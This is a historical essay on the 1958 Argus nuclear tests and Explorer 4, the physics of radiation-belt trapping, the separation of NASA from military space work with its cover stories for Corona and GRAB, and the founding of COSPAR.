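The radiation belts around the Earth, the best-known discovery of the IGY, had a military use almost at once. Van Allen announced the discovery in Washington on 1 May 1958, and on the same day Eisenhower approved Argus, a secret operation to create an artificial belt with nuclear explosions. The public knew the satellite that measured this artificial belt only as a contribution to the IGY.

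### Explorer 1's silent counter

Explorer 1 carried a Geiger counter from Van Allen's group at the State University of Iowa to count cosmic rays. A Geiger counter is a gas-filled tube under high voltage. Each particle that passes through sets off a small electrical discharge, which a circuit counts. Low in the satellite's orbit, the counter registered about 30 counts a second, roughly what the group expected. On some high passes over South America, it registered none. Explorer 1 could not store its readings, so ground stations received only a few minutes of data at a time, and a fault might have caused the zero readings.

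The group's next satellite, which carried a tape recorder built by graduate student George Ludwig, failed to reach orbit on 5 March. Explorer 3 carried another recorder into orbit on 26 March. The recorder stored the readings from an entire orbit of nearly two hours and played them back within seconds when a ground station sent a command. Van Allen could now follow the radiation count all the way around the Earth. It climbed to the highest figure the system could report, dropped to zero for several minutes, returned to the maximum and then fell back to normal. The count recovered on every orbit, so a broken counter was unlikely to explain the zeros.

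The explanation was that there was too much radiation to count. After each discharge a Geiger tube needs a moment to recover, called its dead time, and a particle that arrives too soon adds no count and can prolong the recovery. In a simple model, the recorded rate is

m = n e^(−nτ)

where n is the true number of particles per second and τ is the dead time. If τ is a ten-thousandth of a second, 30 particles a second give 30 counts, but 100,000 give fewer than five. The X-ray tests on a similar counter confirmed that intense radiation could silence it. Van Allen's group concluded that the radiation was at least a thousand times as strong as cosmic rays alone would produce, and that the Earth's magnetic field was holding the particles in place.

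*The First Explorer Satellites* (Ludwig, 2004) links the discovery of the radiation belts to both Explorers. According to *Earth's radiation belts* (Foerstner, 2009), Van Allen later mapped two separate zones using detectors on the Pioneer space probes.

### How a magnetic field traps particles

A magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle sideways, at right angles to both its motion and the field. The push bends the particle's path into a circle without changing its speed. The radius of the circle is

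r = p/(eB)

where p is the particle's momentum across the field, e is its electric charge and B is the strength of the field. About 1,000 kilometres above the equator, an electron with an energy of a million electronvolts, typical of those from nuclear fission, circles with a radius of about 240 metres. That is tiny compared with the Earth, so the electron stays close to one line of the magnetic field.

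Most particles also move along the field, which stretches the circle into a corkscrew. The Earth's field lines rise high over the equator and come down towards the poles, where they crowd together and the field is stronger. As a particle spirals into the stronger field, its path tilts further from the field line. If α is the angle between the path and the field line, and B is the field strength, sin²α/B stays constant. When α reaches 90 degrees, the particle stops advancing and spirals back. A particle that crosses the equator with α at 30 degrees therefore turns back where the field is four times as strong as at the equator.

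This turning place is called a mirror point, and there is one at each end of the field line. An electron from fission with a mirror point 185 miles above New York would travel to the southern hemisphere and back about ten times a second, according to a calculation in *Operation ARGUS 1958*, the official history of the tests (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982). If the mirror point lies too low, the electron hits the air, loses its energy and may cause a glow like the natural aurora.

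The field is also weaker farther from the Earth, so each turn of the corkscrew is slightly wider on the outside than on the inside. This makes electrons drift slowly eastward from one field line to the next. A burst of electrons released in one place can spread into a shell around the planet within a few hours.

### Christofilos's artificial belt

Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the University of California's weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought a nuclear weapon could supply the electrons. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Declassifying ARGUS (1959)* that Christofilos repaired lifts during the Second World War and studied particle physics in his spare time.

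The fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms give off electrons as they decay. Near the ground these electrons travel only a few metres, but several hundred miles up there is almost no air to stop them. Christofilos worked out in late 1957 and early 1958 that the Earth's magnetic field should trap many of them. Explorer 1's results made this seem more plausible, according to Air & Space's *Oldies and Oddities*.

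The Pentagon saw three possible uses for a dense enough shell of electrons. It might damage the arming and fuzing mechanisms of an ICBM warhead passing through it. It might interfere with radio and radar between 50 and 200 megahertz, a range that included the IGY's satellite frequency of 108 megahertz. It might also endanger the crews of future spacecraft.

In February 1958 James Killian, chairman of the president's science advisory committee, called a group of scientists to Livermore to examine the idea. They recommended a test as soon as possible. Eisenhower approved the concept on 6 March, and the Pentagon gave the project to its new research agency, ARPA, where Herbert York, the former director of Livermore, was chief scientist.

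The planners expected a moratorium on nuclear testing that autumn, so they had only five months to prepare a test series, which normally took a year or more. The tests would also be hard to keep secret. If the experiment worked, it would disturb the upper atmosphere around the world, and any country with the right instruments could record the effects. Jones and colleagues explain that the obvious remedy was to keep other nations from knowing when the explosions would happen and what they were for.

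### Explorer 4's two purposes

The plan of early April 1958 already called for satellites to measure the natural radiation before the explosions and then look for the change. This made Explorer 4 easy to present as an IGY satellite, because its first task was an obvious one for geophysicists after Van Allen's discovery. The public explanation, that it would study the newly discovered radiation, was true but omitted the nuclear explosions.

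Van Allen's group supplied the instruments. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says he was working in May 1958 on instruments to monitor the blasts, so he knew about Argus at least three months before the first explosion. He had probably heard of it earlier, because the planners settled the main scientific requirements at a conference on 17 April and needed someone who could build a radiation detector for a July launch. The dates alone do not show whether he knew on 1 May, when he described the natural belts to the public.

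Explorer 4 was launched on 26 July, and more than forty ground stations tracked it or recorded its telemetry. The organisations responsible for the IGY's tracking also took part. The Naval Research Laboratory ran Minitrack for the project when needed, and the Smithsonian's observatory supplied optical tracking and the final orbits. Local scientists who helped at stations abroad were therefore supporting a weapons experiment, most of them presumably without knowing it.

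Explorer 4's orbit was public, and King-Hele and Merson used it in their 1959 measurement of the Earth's bulge. The government kept secret the satellite's purpose and the part of the instrument data that would have revealed it.

A backup, Explorer 5, failed to reach orbit. Jones and colleagues give the date as 10 August, but the date usually given is 24 August. The Navy also tried to launch small satellites from a fighter aircraft, and all six attempts failed.

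### Three explosions over the South Atlantic

Task Force 88, nine ships with about 4,500 men, carried out the tests. Most of the men did not know the purpose of the tests. The official story was that the Atlantic ships were trying out new equipment in different climates and that the missile ship, the *Norton Sound*, was going to fire rockets in a remote part of the Pacific. The *Albemarle*, which would watch for effects near the Azores, had just left a shipyard and could plausibly be on a trial cruise. Its instruments included radiometers, receivers and optical equipment from the IGY programme.

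The South Atlantic was a good site for physical reasons as well as for secrecy. The available rocket, the X-17a, could not reach the desired field lines from the usual Pacific test site near the equator, but the same lines are lower at higher latitudes. Their northern ends lay near the Azores, within reach of American bases. The ships were also just east of a region off Brazil where the magnetic field dips, so electrons drifting eastward would travel most of the way around the world before they reached the dip and began to hit the air.

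The rocket was barely ready. Two of its four test flights failed, and in one of them the top stage and its dummy warhead came down within 300 feet of the *Norton Sound*. Because the operation was secret, ships could not be given the usual public warning, so aircraft searched the sea for 300 nautical miles around before each firing. The history reports no significant radiation exposure among the crews, although its compilers could not locate the individual records.

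The official yield was 1 to 2 kilotons for each explosion, and Air & Space gives 1.7. Their altitudes are much less certain. The 1982 history puts all three between 125 and 300 miles and says that the government had not released the exact figures. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Argus* (1997) gives a wider range, and other published lists disagree with it, especially about the third:

| Explosion | Launch (GMT) | Altitude, Nuclear Weapon Archive | Other published figures | Performance |
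| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argus 1 | 27 August, 02:20 | 100 miles (160 km) | 170 to 200 km | Off course and too low |
| Argus 2 | 30 August, 03:10 | 182 miles (290 km) | 256 to 310 km | Too low, perhaps because the third stage failed |
| Argus 3 | 6 September, 22:05 | 466 miles (750 km) | 539 to 794 km | Reached the planned altitude |

All three explosions produced a shell of electrons that Explorer 4 could detect. After the first, the satellite passed through a band about 200 miles thick, high above Haiti and Mexico, where the count was two to five times the natural level. Sounding rockets missed this shell, but those fired from Virginia, Florida and Puerto Rico after the second explosion found a clear increase in electrons. The third explosion caused a mild auroral glow that the *Albemarle*'s crew could see from near the Azores.

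The second result confused the scientists at first, because the readings seemed to lie along the same line as those from Argus 1, although the ships had moved south. The satellite's calculated position was wrong by almost two minutes of travel, or about 900 kilometres. When the scientists corrected the error, the readings lay where theory had predicted.

Christofilos was right about the trapping, but the military results were poor. Jones and colleagues report that the shell interfered with radar. The belts faded within weeks, however, and Air & Space concludes that they were too weak and brief to harm missiles.

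The explosions were more useful to geophysicists. Nobody knew exactly when or where the particles in the natural belts had entered the field, but the Argus electrons had a known starting time and place. Hess (1964) writes in the NASA report *The Effects of High Altitude Explosions* that they gave information on the stability of particle orbits. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's article adds that several people had at first suspected that the natural belts were debris from a secret Soviet explosion. According to this reader, Argus helped rule this out because its electrons soon disappeared while the natural belts remained.

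### Teak and the observers at Apia

Another American test that summer showed how hard it was to hide an explosion at high altitude. In the Teak test, a 3.8-megaton weapon exploded about 77 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific on 1 August 1958, Greenwich time. IGY observers at Apia in Western Samoa, more than 3,000 kilometres to the south, saw an aurora, which is extremely rare so close to the equator. Apia lies near the southern end of the magnetic field lines that pass over Johnston Island, so electrons from the explosion could have followed the lines across the equator and struck the air above Samoa.

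The observers were watching the sky for the IGY, so they could notice that something was wrong without knowing about the test. The time and place of the glow pointed to an explosion. Teak also disrupted long-distance radio over much of the Pacific. Jones and colleagues attribute this to radioactive debris in the ionosphere, not to the effect Christofilos had predicted.

The Apia case is only partial evidence that an open network can expose a secret act. Teak was an enormous explosion in a test series that the United States did not try to conceal. The same history calls Argus the only clandestine series in seventeen years of atmospheric testing. The Argus weapons were about two thousand times smaller than Teak's, and clouds near the Azores hid any glow from the second Argus explosion.

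Instruments far from the ships still recorded Argus. NASA describes sudden magnetic disturbances from Sweden to Arizona. Scientists used their timing to identify two waves, one travelling at 1,860 miles per second and the other at less than a quarter of that speed. They could calculate these speeds only if they knew when the explosions had taken place. Without those times, a disturbance lasting a few seconds did not stand out on a chart. The planners had been right that they could not hide the effects but could make them hard to explain.

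### How the secret came out

The Argus tests were probably not completely secret, although the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2021) still says they took place "in complete secrecy". The New York Times later claimed to have known about Argus well before the first explosion. If so, it withheld the story for at least six and a half months, until after the IGY had ended.

Scientists were also becoming impatient. On 21 February 1959 Van Allen wrote to Killian, enclosing a secret memorandum that asked for the results to be released. Wellerstein, who found the letter, reproduces his three arguments. Van Allen thought continued classification served little practical purpose, since even scientists without clearances knew of the idea. He also argued that a full report would bring the United States prestige, and that if the government delayed, the Soviet Union might perform a similar experiment, publish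 first and leave the Americans "again 'Sputniked'" in the eyes of the world.

He called Argus "the greatest geophysical experiment ever conducted by man". This appealed to national prestige, which was more likely to persuade the White House than an argument that the IGY's principles required publication. He did not make that argument, although he might have believed it.

The Pentagon was already working on declassification when the Times telephoned to say that it was about to publish, so officials decided to release what they could at the same time. The story, by Hanson Baldwin and Walter Sullivan, appeared on 19 March 1959, and the government confirmed the tests that day. It is hard to credit the disclosure to the newspaper or the Pentagon alone. Van Allen's letter shows that scientists already wanted disclosure when the newspaper forced the date, but nobody knows how long the Pentagon would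 otherwise have taken.

On 29 April the National Academy of Sciences held a symposium on the Argus results, and papers appeared in scientific journals that summer. The catalogue record for *Operation Argus. Satellite measurements* lists one in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* for August 1959.

The military reports took much longer to come out. The same record lists a report on the sounding rockets under August 1984. In another report, the Defense Nuclear Agency explains that its staff removed classified material before release. Geophysicists in 1959 could therefore read about the electrons, but not about everything the Pentagon had learned from them.

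### Did Argus break the IGY's rules?

The strongest objection to Argus is that the US government presented Explorer 4 as a contribution to a programme of shared observations while keeping part of its purpose and results secret. The government also used tracking networks that other countries had joined to support open science.

Argus also altered the phenomena that the IGY was measuring. IGY observers were recording the aurora, the magnetic field and the ionosphere, and for several weeks their records could include effects that a few of their colleagues had deliberately caused. Sputnik 3 was still in orbit with its radiation counters, and anyone who analysed its readings from those weeks without knowing about Argus could have mistaken electrons from the explosions for natural ones.

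Wellerstein objects more generally that a few officials and scientists approved an experiment on the whole planet in secret, so outsiders could not ask what would happen if the predictions were wrong. Argus did little lasting harm, but in 1962 a far larger American explosion, Starfish Prime, damaged several satellites. According to Wellerstein, the historian James Fleming, who wrote *Iowa Enters the Space Age* (2011), apparently argued in a talk that Van Allen came to regret disturbing the natural belts. That account is second-hand. In February 1959, Van Allen was proud of the experiment.

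The defence has some merit. The explosions were a Pentagon operation and were not part of the IGY programme. Explorer 4 did measure the natural belts. The IGY's rules also left the release of raw data to whoever had launched the rocket. Publication within a year was quick for nuclear testing, and probably no slower than for many ordinary experiments.

This is a better answer to the complaint about withheld results than to the complaint about the lack of advance warning. *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim* recounts that the United States had described its other satellite plans in considerable detail so that scientists elsewhere could make matching measurements by other methods. To do the same for Argus, they needed to know the date in advance. A magnetic observatory could then have run its recorder faster for a few hours, and an aurora watcher in the Azores could have pointed a camera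 at the right part of the sky. By March 1959, they could only search the records they happened to have.

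## Dividing civilian from military space work

While Van Allen's group was preparing the instruments for Explorer 4, Congress was debating a law to put civilian and military space work under different agencies. Eisenhower signed it on 29 July 1958, three days after the satellite was launched.

A government can keep open work apart from secret work in three ways:

- by project, so that one organisation does both and officials decide for each satellite what to publish;
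- by agency, so that a civilian body does the open work and a military one does the secret work;
- by cover story, so that secret work goes on in public view and officials give a harmless explanation for it.

In 1958 the United States moved from separating by project to separating by agency, but it continued to use cover stories.

The older arrangement, separating civilian and military work by project, went back to the Army's V-2 flights. According to Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, the armed services were still responsible for launching every satellite in September 1957, whether its payload was scientific, like Vanguard's, or military, like that of the Air Force's planned reconnaissance satellite, WS 117L. Even after Sputnik, some Pentagon advisers wanted to keep this system. They proposed that the Department of Defense allot rockets to military and scientific users after consulting the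 National Academy of Sciences and the National Science Foundation.

### ARPA takes space away from the services

Sputnik led the armed services to compete for roles in space. On 10 October 1957 the Air Force combined three studies of piloted spacecraft into one project, Dyna-Soar. Later that month the Army proposed its own reconnaissance satellite, although the Air Force was already developing one. In December the Air Force opened a Directorate of Astronautics, then closed it three days later because Quarles and other civilian officials objected.

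Eisenhower thought the services were more interested in claiming jurisdiction than in doing their jobs, and wondered aloud whether missiles needed a fourth service. In November his new defense secretary, Neil McElroy, proposed a central office that would have its own budget and award contracts to the services, universities and companies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. So did Schriever, who wanted an office that set policy but did not manage programmes.

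Eisenhower settled the matter on 7 February 1958, and the office became the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), under Roy Johnson, a General Electric executive. ARPA took over all the military space programmes, including WS 117L, weather satellites and plans to put a man in space. This put them under one manager but kept them inside the Pentagon. ARPA also ran the Argus tests that summer. It lost most of the space programmes in 1959, when the Pentagon began handing them back to the services.

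At the same meeting, Killian and Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, recommended a simpler reconnaissance satellite that would send its film back to Earth in a capsule. This project became Corona. Eisenhower decided the next day that he wanted it in the new agency, "doing what CIA wanted them to do", according to the record Day quotes.

Three weeks later, ARPA told the Air Force in writing to drop the interim reconnaissance satellite that was to fly on the Thor missile. The same memorandum authorised Thor flights to test a new space vehicle and bring back biological specimens. But the reconnaissance project continued on those flights, so ARPA, less than a month old, was providing cover for a CIA project.

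### The case for a civilian agency

Nobody had yet decided who should run scientific spaceflight. In a memorandum at the end of December 1957, Killian reported that scientists did not want the military to control purely scientific research. He described two solutions: a central laboratory within the Pentagon, free to do basic research, or a new civilian agency built around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which did research on aircraft. He did not choose between them but argued that the programme had to attract the country's best scientists, not only "space cadets".

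Eisenhower at first preferred to leave all space work to the Pentagon. On 4 February 1958 he told Republican senators that military projects mattered most and that a second agency would duplicate their work. Killian doubted that the Pentagon would look after civilian scientists' interests. Vice President Richard Nixon argued that an entirely separate civilian programme would do most for America's position in the world.

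By 5 March Eisenhower had changed his mind and ordered his staff to draft a bill. Nixon's argument resembled the government's reason in 1955 for attaching its first satellite to the IGY. Killian had also made the practical argument to Eisenhower that a space programme would not achieve much without good scientists.

Three weeks later, the President's Science Advisory Committee made the public case in *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958). Killian's committee wrote it for general readers, and Eisenhower recommended it to "all the people of the earth". The committee gave four reasons for going into space: curiosity, defence, national prestige and science. It listed experiments in a rough order, from geophysics to landing people on the Moon, without giving dates. It also suggested that the IGY might serve as a model for international exploration.

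The committee acknowledged the rockets' military origins, writing that a "purely military enterprise" had opened the way to exploration. It wrote that research need not be exorbitantly expensive because the engines already existed or were being developed for military use. Its argument that a civilian programme would be affordable therefore assumed that scientists would keep using military rockets.

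### Bargaining over the Space Act

The bill went to Congress on 2 April. Its most difficult provision set the boundary between the civilian space agency and the Department of Defense. Pentagon officials thought the administration's draft gave them too little authority, and the final law, the Space Act, gave them more. It put the civilian agency in charge of American space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or the country's defence. The Department of Defense kept those activities and the research they required. The president would decide doubtful cases.

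The word "primarily" made the rule workable, because most satellites had some use to both civilian and military agencies. It also let an agency add a secondary purpose to a satellite without changing who was responsible for it. The clause did not mention intelligence or the CIA.

Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, strongly influenced the law. The Senate wanted a strong policy board, which became the National Aeronautics and Space Council. Eisenhower disliked the idea of a board that might constrain him, so Johnson suggested that the president chair it.

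Congress also created a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee, with equal numbers from NASA and the defence side. The two agencies had to keep each other "fully and currently informed" through the committee, and either could take a disagreement to the president. The law also required each side to pass on discoveries that were useful to the other. The committee could only advise, and in 1960 the agencies set up a stronger coordinating board.

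The Act required NASA to give its results the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination". The public could inspect NASA's information unless it was classified or another law required secrecy. The administrator could not use the Act to withhold anything from the responsible committees of Congress. But NASA had to leave classified material out of its regular reports, and it counted as a defence agency under the law on secret patents.

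These rules were firmer than the IGY's because NASA was legally required to publish, while the IGY had depended on what each country was willing to share. But the requirement did not cover classified work or apply to ARPA.

### What moved to NASA

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 under T. Keith Glennan, a university president. It absorbed NACA completely, then took over projects from the armed services in stages:

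| Date | What NASA took over | Previous owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 October 1958 | About 8,000 staff and three main laboratories, in Virginia, California and Ohio | NACA |
| 1 October 1958 | Vanguard and about 150 of its staff | Naval Research Laboratory |
| 1 October 1958 | Several lunar probes and scientific satellites, and work on a very large rocket engine | ARPA and the services |
| December 1958 | The Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Army |
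| 1960 | Von Braun's rocket team, more than 4,000 people | Army |

Hagen and Newell both moved to NASA with the Navy's scientists, some of whom stayed in the same building until NASA could build them a new centre. The Army resisted losing von Braun, and Glennan had to wait almost two years for von Braun's team. The law also made later transfers harder. Until the end of 1958 the president only had to report a transfer to Congress, but after that Congress had sixty days to block it.

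The largest military space projects stayed with the military. On 31 July, two days after signing the Space Act, Eisenhower let the Pentagon continue planning its eight reconnaissance test satellites. According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting* (1958), he reserved the decision to launch them for himself, using wording that Killian had drafted.

NASA still depended on military rockets, equipment, crews and schedules for its launches. Ten days after it opened, an Air Force crew launched its first spacecraft, the lunar probe Pioneer 1, on a rocket based on the Thor missile. Its first astronauts flew on the Army's Redstone and the Air Force's Atlas. Air University Press' *Assured Access* (2021) describes Air Force launchers, many of which began as refurbished missiles, carrying payloads for NASA, the Pentagon and the NRO. NASA's payloads and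 results could be public even when details of the rocket were not.

### Corona becomes Discoverer

Corona's planners first meant to hide it inside WS 117L, but press coverage made that impossible. Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019) reports that newspapers were already calling the supposedly secret WS 117L programme "Big Brother" and "Spy in the Sky". By September 1958 the planners also feared that foreign hostility to any overflight might lead senior officials to cancel a project openly linked to reconnaissance.

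Bissell (1958), in *Project CORONA*, explained the new approach to the White House on 5 November. Anyone outside Vandenberg Air Force Base in California could watch the Thor launches, so saying nothing would encourage speculation. He proposed to admit that the Air Force was developing a reconnaissance satellite for the larger Atlas rocket, and to present the Thor flights as a separate series of experiments. His draft called the series "Discovery", which soon became Discoverer.

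The cover plan had to explain everything that an observer could see:

- The satellites flew over the poles because range safety ruled out launching eastward, and launching westward would waste the speed of the Earth's rotation.
- They orbited low because they were heavy and the rocket could lift them no higher.
- They returned capsules because engineers wanted to practise recovery and bring live animals home.
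- ARPA classified some results because they might help later military systems.

Much of this was true, although the plan did not mention the cameras. Vandenberg's coastline did favour polar launches, and engineers did need to learn how to recover capsules.

Bissell wanted to give military and company staff working on the project a more detailed cover story than the public received, partly classified, so that they would not guess the truth. The planners also intended to arrange leaks inside Lockheed, which built the satellite's upper stage. The company's secret workshop would request technical data on subjects unrelated to cameras, so that colleagues would draw the wrong conclusion.

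Bissell also wanted real payloads to "live out" the cover story. The plan reserved five flights for biology, including two spares, and the press release would link the flights to a joint NASA and ARPA man-in-space programme. NASA had not asked for these experiments, but agreed to support them as useful to human spaceflight. Killian had supported a civilian agency, but he read the paper five weeks after NASA opened and found it satisfactory, evidently accepting the use of NASA's name in a cover story.

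Discoverer 3 carried four mice in June 1959 but failed to reach orbit. Officials kept preparing to fly a larger animal, and the contents page of the draft *General History of Discoverer* lists a news release approved for use after a primate launch. That launch never took place. The first successful reconnaissance mission began on 18 August 1960.

The planners were wary of a purely scientific cover story. They wanted press releases to emphasise hardware development, because a promise of scientific data would bring requests from the many scientists who thought they had a right to it. The IGY had helped create that expectation.

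The cover story may have misled some of the president's own advisers. The State Department's papers for the July 1958 Council meeting include a schedule of 10 to 19 Thor flights over the Soviet Union, beginning that November. The schedule marks these flights "No" in the column for reconnaissance equipment. Eisenhower, Killian and Quarles knew about Corona, but an official who relied on the schedule would have thought the first cameras would fly over the Soviet Union in March 1960.

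### GRAB's two experiments

The Naval Research Laboratory gave Vanguard to NASA but still knew how to build small satellites. *Raising the Periscope... Grab and Poppy* (McDonald and Moreno, 2005) traces the laboratory's next satellite to March 1958, when a snowstorm stranded Reid Mayo, a laboratory engineer, in a Pennsylvania restaurant. Mayo had designed radar receivers for submarine periscopes. On a paper placemat, he calculated that a similar receiver in a 20-inch Vanguard sphere could pick up Soviet radars from altitudes of up to 600 miles.

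The advantage was mainly one of distance. From a height h, the horizon is at a distance along the ground of

d = R arccos[R/(R + h)]

where R is the Earth's radius and the angle is in radians. For an aircraft at 40,000 feet, d is about 245 miles. For a satellite at 600 miles, it is about 2,050. Aircraft and ground stations outside the Soviet border had often been able to study only radars less than 200 miles inside the country.

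The satellite, GRAB, received a radar's pulses and sent a matching signal to small receiving stations abroad. Operators recorded the signals on tape, and couriers took the tapes back to the laboratory, which passed them to the National Security Agency and the Strategic Air Command. Analysts used the tapes to locate air defences and look for new types of radar.

The name stood for Galactic Radiation and Background, and the satellite also carried a genuine solar experiment, later called SolRad, which measured the Sun's X-rays and ultraviolet light and helped scientists explain how solar flares disrupt long-distance radio. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Galactic Radiation and Background (GRAB) Satellite Declassified* (1998) notes that the Pentagon announced the solar experiment, while fewer than 200 officials in Washington had access to the radar project. GRAB went into orbit on 22 June 1960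 beside a Transit navigation satellite. The next day's Washington Post called the pair a "Big Space Gain for U.S."

Like Explorer 4, GRAB combined public science with a secret purpose. Van Allen had known about Argus, but according to Drew Ex Machina's *Vintage Micro* (2014), the scientists working on SolRad's instruments did not learn about the radar receiver until 1998. They could still publish their measurements, so the secrecy did little harm to their science, but they had no say in whether their names were used for an intelligence operation.

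GRAB did not break the Space Act, because it was a Navy satellite and the law gave the Pentagon responsibility for defence work without forbidding it to do science. An outsider therefore could not tell from the division between the agencies whether a military satellite with a scientific payload was mainly scientific.

### One system in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union did not create a civilian space agency. Korolev's bureau kept building missiles and spacecraft, the military launched them, and the Academy of Sciences supplied the public spokesmen. When Soviet reconnaissance satellites began flying in 1962, the government numbered them in its Kosmos series, alongside scientific satellites, and described the whole series as research. The reconnaissance satellites were closely related in design to the spacecraft that had carried Yuri Gagarin.

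Using one organisation for both civilian and military space work saved the Soviet Union the cost of a second and made it easy to hide failures and purposes. It also meant that no Soviet body could promise foreign scientists information about a launch and be sure of delivering it.

The National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959) said that the Soviet Union gained from hiding its failures, and that Soviet successes had made even its "baldest propaganda claims" believable in the United States and abroad. At the end of 1959, there was little sign that secrecy had damaged Soviet credibility.

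### Was the separation worth it?

Supporters of separation expected it to make American openness more credible. There is some evidence that it did, since NASA had a public budget and a duty to publish, and reporters could watch its rockets fail. An open launch did not require a civilian agency, because reporters had also watched Vanguard fail when the Navy was running it. But NASA's openness was based on a law, which was harder to abandon than a promise made for an eighteen-month programme.

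The separation also gave foreign scientists a civilian partner. The Act let NASA cooperate with other countries under the president's guidance, and NASA took over a tracking network that the US Army had partly run. NASA could not promise partners that their work would have no military use. The 1959 policy paper acknowledged that the results of peaceful agreements might have military implications, and that this could limit the agreements' scope. The satellite uses it listed included weather, communications, navigation and mapping, all of which served both civilian and military users.

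Congress turned the bill into law in less than four months. That speed is limited evidence of support for separating civilian from military work, because after Sputnik Congress would probably have approved any serious plan for a larger space programme. Congress did gain a right to information about NASA that it did not have for a CIA project like Corona.

The most obvious drawback was duplication, as Eisenhower had predicted. Day finds that creating NASA duplicated work already under way in the Pentagon, and that letting NASA develop its own rockets made this worse. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, cancelled Dyna-Soar and tried to reduce the overlap elsewhere, with limited success. However, the three services had been duplicating each other's work before NASA existed, and its creation removed the Army as a major competitor.

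A more serious objection is that a trusted civilian agency can be used to provide cover stories. The Discoverer plan used NASA's reputation to cover flights that NASA did not control. The U-2 cover story did more damage. On 5 May 1960, the Soviet Union announced that it had shot down an American aircraft. NASA, which had opened nineteen months earlier, then gave the press a false statement on behalf of the CIA, saying that one of its weather research planes was missing over Turkey. Two days later, Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and had admitted to spying.

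## COSPAR and cooperation after 1958

NASA's duty to publish did not bind other countries. Scientists had relied on the IGY for exchanges with them, but it was about to end while Vanguard 1 was still transmitting and the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing more launches. The Moscow assembly had also left the dispute over recordings and codes unresolved, and no one would be responsible for settling it once CSAGI finished its work.

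### Finding a host

NATO's staff suggested joint space projects under the alliance's name. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, declined the proposal with guidance from the State Department, because Congress had only recently kept the scientific programme from coming under Pentagon control. He pointed out that member countries could approach NASA directly.

In October 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions, which had sponsored the IGY, created the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR). It first met in London that November, under the Dutch astronomer Hendrik van de Hulst. Logsdon writes in *The Development of International Space Cooperation* that the United States had urged the council to create the committee. The officials who shaped NASA's foreign policy, including Dryden and Newell, had worked on the IGY and knew the people involved.

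Fellous and Tinjod (2018), in *COSPAR, a young 60-year old space research organisation*, describe COSPAR's aim as providing an independent forum outside the United Nations. The Soviet Union was boycotting the UN's new space committee, but its Academy of Sciences belonged to COSPAR, and in March 1959 a UN official suggested that the Secretary-General seek scientific advice from COSPAR. The UN committee later recommended against creating a new space agency. The international radio science union, URSI (1959), reprinted the committee's report, which describes scientists' own work as the main body of peaceful space activity and the work of intergovernmental organisations as ancillary.

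### What the charter covered

Under its charter (COSPAR, 1986), COSPAR's task is to further scientific investigations that use rockets or rocket-launched vehicles. The charter limits the committee to "fundamental research", which excluded reconnaissance and weapons. It also lists propulsion, rocket construction, and guidance and control as subjects the committee would not normally take up.

The charter therefore set aside the launcher, one of five parts of a satellite project that a government can disclose or keep secret separately, and left scientists free to discuss two others, the orbit and the instrument data. A scientist could present a measurement of the radiation belts without explaining the rocket that had carried the counter. The International Science Council, COSPAR's present parent body, says COSPAR emphasizes the exchange of "results, information and opinions".

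Two other clauses limited what COSPAR could do. Countries had to settle any arrangement involving national territory, such as a tracking station, among themselves. COSPAR, as a non-political body, would not recommend that one nation give another specific assistance, although members could informally propose and discuss such help at its meetings. As in the IGY, each country paid for its own research.

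### Fedorov's demand

COSPAR began with ten national members and seven scientific unions. Seven countries had seats because they launched satellites or did basic research with rockets: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. India, Peru and South Africa had tracking stations and held elected seats for three years. The Soviet Union was the only national member from the Soviet bloc, although the rule for membership looked technical. Czechoslovakia had no seat, though Buchar's group there had measured the Earth's bulge using Sputnik 2.

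The second meeting took place in The Hague from 12 to 14 March 1959. Instead of Blagonravov, the Soviet Academy sent Evgenii Fedorov, the meteorologist who had decided which Soviet articles about the satellite could be published. He demanded that COSPAR admit the other countries of the Soviet bloc, and Ukraine and Byelorussia as independent members. Those two Soviet republics already had their own seats at the UN. The Americans replied that this was like asking for separate seats for Texas and New York. When the committee refused, Fedorov read out what seemed to be a prepared statement that the Soviet Union would be unable to take part.

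Richard Porter, the American delegate, proposed instead that any nation could join if it was interested in space activities and engaged in them in some way, and the committee adopted this rule. It allowed the Soviet Union's allies to join without giving extra seats to its republics. The committee also agreed to have one Soviet and one American vice-president on its executive, so that both powers would keep a place in the leadership however the membership grew. The revised charter preserved this arrangement, and Blagonravov returned as the Soviet representative.

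Little of this reached the public at the time. Van de Hulst told reporters that members generally thought COSPAR did not represent the world's scientists well enough, and that they had sent suggestions to the parent council. When a Dutch journalist challenged Fedorov about Soviet willingness to share data, he answered that his country had kept all its agreements on exchanging data. This may well have been true, since the IGY's agreements on satellites had required little.

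### The American launch offer

Porter had also brought to The Hague an American offer to launch other countries' experiments, either one at a time on American satellites or as a complete satellite. Logsdon reprints the correspondence, which shows how NASA decided what to promise.

On 11 March Newell telephoned Dryden from the Netherlands to ask whether the delegation could be more specific. Dryden authorised a definite offer of a rocket for a payload of 150 to 500 pounds. He had the Scout or the Thor-Delta in mind, but the delegation was not to name either. COSPAR would recommend the payload, which also had to be acceptable to NASA and pass its tests. Someone had asked whether foreign scientists could attend the launch. Dryden suggested avoiding the question, because NASA could not make commitments for the Atlantic or Pacific missile ranges.

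Porter's letter to van de Hulst, dated 14 March, reduced the payload to between 100 and 300 pounds and offered orbits from 200 to 2,000 miles high. For single experiments, it described three ways to take part:

- the foreign scientist could come to an American laboratory to build, calibrate and install the instrument;
- an American scientist could represent the foreign one and consult him as the work went on;
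- as a last resort, the foreign scientist could send a finished "black box" for the Americans to install, though Porter warned that this would seldom be practical.

The letter did not mention the launch site or who could visit it. A foreign scientist could therefore get an instrument into orbit without any right to see the launcher.

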